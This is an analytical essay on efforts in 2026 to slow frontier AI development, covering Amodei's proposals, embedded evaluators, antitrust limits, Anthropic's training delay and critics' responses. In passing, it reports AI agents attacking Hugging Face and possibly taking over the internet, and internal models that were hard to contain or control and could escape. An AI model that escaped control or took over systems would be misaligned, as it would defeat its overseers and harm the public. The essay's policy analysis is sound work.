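In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast AI should be developed. Since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. By pacing, he meant that companies should keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm their safety.

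His plan had three steps, which didn't have to come strictly in order.

1. Each leading company lets independent evaluators work inside it with access like that of employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
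3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. The idea comes partly from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic gives up some secrecy and risks embarrassment, but the step doesn't slow the company down. The step is useful mainly because it could make other promises checkable. If every company had evaluators, each could learn, without seeing its rivals' technical secrets, whether they were keeping to an agreed pace. This would give them the early warning that the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need.

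This only works if the evaluators are independent. The government appoints a bank's supervisors, so the bank can't dismiss them, but a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can presumably stop inviting them. Trent (2026) distrusted the whole proposal, arguing in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that warnings of catastrophe have long been Anthropic's marketing and that slowing frontier development would protect the companies already at the frontier.

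Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei within hours, according to Trent. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, took their agreement as a sign that the idea of a global slowdown was gaining support. It suggested that the rivals were not simply unwilling to slow down. But like Musk's signature in 2023, their public agreement did not require them to give anything up or commit them to any action.

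The American government gave the first step some support. On September 29, several companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, named six companies that had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The list includes the company missing from the July letter. Because all six have the same deadline, none has to go first. But the commitments Reuters described concern oversight, and a company can meet them without slowing down.

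### The antitrust obstacle

Amodei's second step may be illegal without the government's help. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. An airline may decide to cut flights, for example, but may not agree with a rival that both will do so. An agreement among AI companies to delay better models could look much the same, even if its purpose was safety. Amodei admitted that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, also expected antitrust problems.

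A lawsuit soon showed that the worry was realistic. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The subscribers may well lose, because expressing the same opinion isn't necessarily an agreement and the companies hadn't slowed down together. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to tell executives to keep quiet about slowing down.

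If companies are in an assurance game, each needs to hear the others say publicly that they would slow down if everyone did. But a plaintiff would quote those same statements as evidence of a conspiracy. Talking privately would look worse in court and do less to create common knowledge across the industry.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They can both be right, because OpenAI could pause its own training without permission, whereas a joint limit on speed would need legal cover. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety talks are acceptable. An exemption might make it easier for companies to coordinate, but it could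 also protect those whose real aim was to avoid competing.

A simpler way around the problem is for companies to ask the government together for a rule, which they are generally allowed to do. If Congress passes a law that limits everyone's speed, they don't need an agreement with one another. The July letter was addressed to the government, and by the end of November Amodei was asking Congress for such a law.

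### Staff fears in November

Before he did so, Axios had reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

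This is more specific than a general fear of extinction, because it concerns systems these people could observe. Still, it is unclear how common the view was. By Trask's July figures, the two companies had about 16,000 employees, so "many" might mean a small minority. Not all insiders took part reluctantly, either. According to Lotz, Axios had also reported that some people at Anthropic expected humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems safely instead of fighting to keep control. Amodei disputed that reporting and rejected the idea.

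Holding a model back from customers costs a company revenue but may not reduce the danger much. A model that staff use to build the next one can still speed up the race or escape. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

### What Anthropic did alone

On November 30 Amodei published the second part of his essay, which proposed a federal law requiring companies to assess the risks of their models and have them tested and audited. The law would also put evaluators inside the companies, limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and block models that reach certain levels of capability before safety has caught up. Amodei wanted it to set a minimum that states could exceed. He also announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for Congress.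 Constantin (2026) describes these steps in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

| Step | Cost to Anthropic | Could outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start training the next generation of models in January instead of November | At least six weeks of its lead | Only with access to its computers or records |
| Hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Sales from late launches | They can see what is on sale, but not why |
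| Move more than 100 technical staff, including senior leaders, from improving capabilities to safety and security | Slower work on new capabilities | Only from inside the company |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones | Up to two weeks for each model | Only from inside the company |

The delay in training is the biggest sacrifice of these. Amodei called it very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so six weeks would use up between 12% and 23% of a lead of that size. He said the delay will grow if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and that no incident forced the decision. The absence of an incident makes the delay better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed failures of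 OpenAI's own systems.

Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, since other news may have moved the price, and investors may have thought that a safer model would make more money later. But chief executives can no longer cite Anthropic as evidence that investors would punish a six-week delay.

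The release hold has not stopped every release. Constantin reported that some launches slipped, but Anthropic still released a new public model in November, which it described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

None of these steps formally depended on what rivals did, but the length of the waiting period suggests how much rivals' actions matter. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters), which is four to six times the 14 days Anthropic will accept alone. We would expect this from a conditional cooperator. A company that only wanted to slow its competitors would also ask for a longer wait in law, but it would have less reason to start waiting first. Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and said the period might grow, so the gap may shrink.

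Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumed for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would need six more generations to become overwhelmingly capable. Six waits of 14 days would then add only 12 weeks, and probably less, because the company could keep using its older models during each wait.

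### What kept going

Anthropic is slowing down from a much higher speed than a year earlier. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. ABC News reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Even if the six-week delay stopped all progress, the other 46 weeks of the year, at twice the old speed, would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old one. In practice, much of the company's other research will continue during the delay.

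Its rivals kept developing AI too. On November 29, the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people, and safety standards shared by all companies. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it comical that Altman worried about a speed he could do something about.

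That is a little unfair, since one company's delay may not slow its rivals. But this doesn't fully answer the criticism, because Anthropic had just shown that a company can choose to wait at least six weeks, and OpenAI itself had paused twice.

Anthropic also had a financial reason not to slow down. Eleven days before announcing the delay, it sold shares to the public for $81 billion, the largest such offering on record. Karpf had taken the planned sale as a sign that Amodei wasn't worried enough. Supporters can reply that Anthropic announced the delay after the sale, when doing so risked disappointing its new shareholders.

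Mowshowitz's view lies between these. He was enthusiastic about the July letter and said it made him more hopeful that humanity would survive. He also agreed with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause. But if he is right that even Anthropic's safety practices fall far short, slowing down to adopt practices like them would gain time without solving the problem.

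Opponents of slowing down think even modest delays could do harm. Axios reported that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth depended on shares. A slowdown could therefore hurt many people who have no part in building AI. It could also let China take the lead, since companies there are releasing increasingly capable models that anyone can download. Others fear that a temporary limit would become permanent. An OpenAI employee who signed the July letter promised to fight an endless series of requirements that nobody could meet.

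The stock market argument shows that slowing down would be expensive, but it has no bearing on how likely a disaster is. The argument about China is more serious, because a Chinese company that filled the gap would undo much of what American restraint achieved. Amodei answers that America can also hold China back, for example with tighter controls on advanced chips, and that its lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. A lead of 6 to 12 months leaves room for a six-week delay, but not for a halt lasting years unless China joined it.
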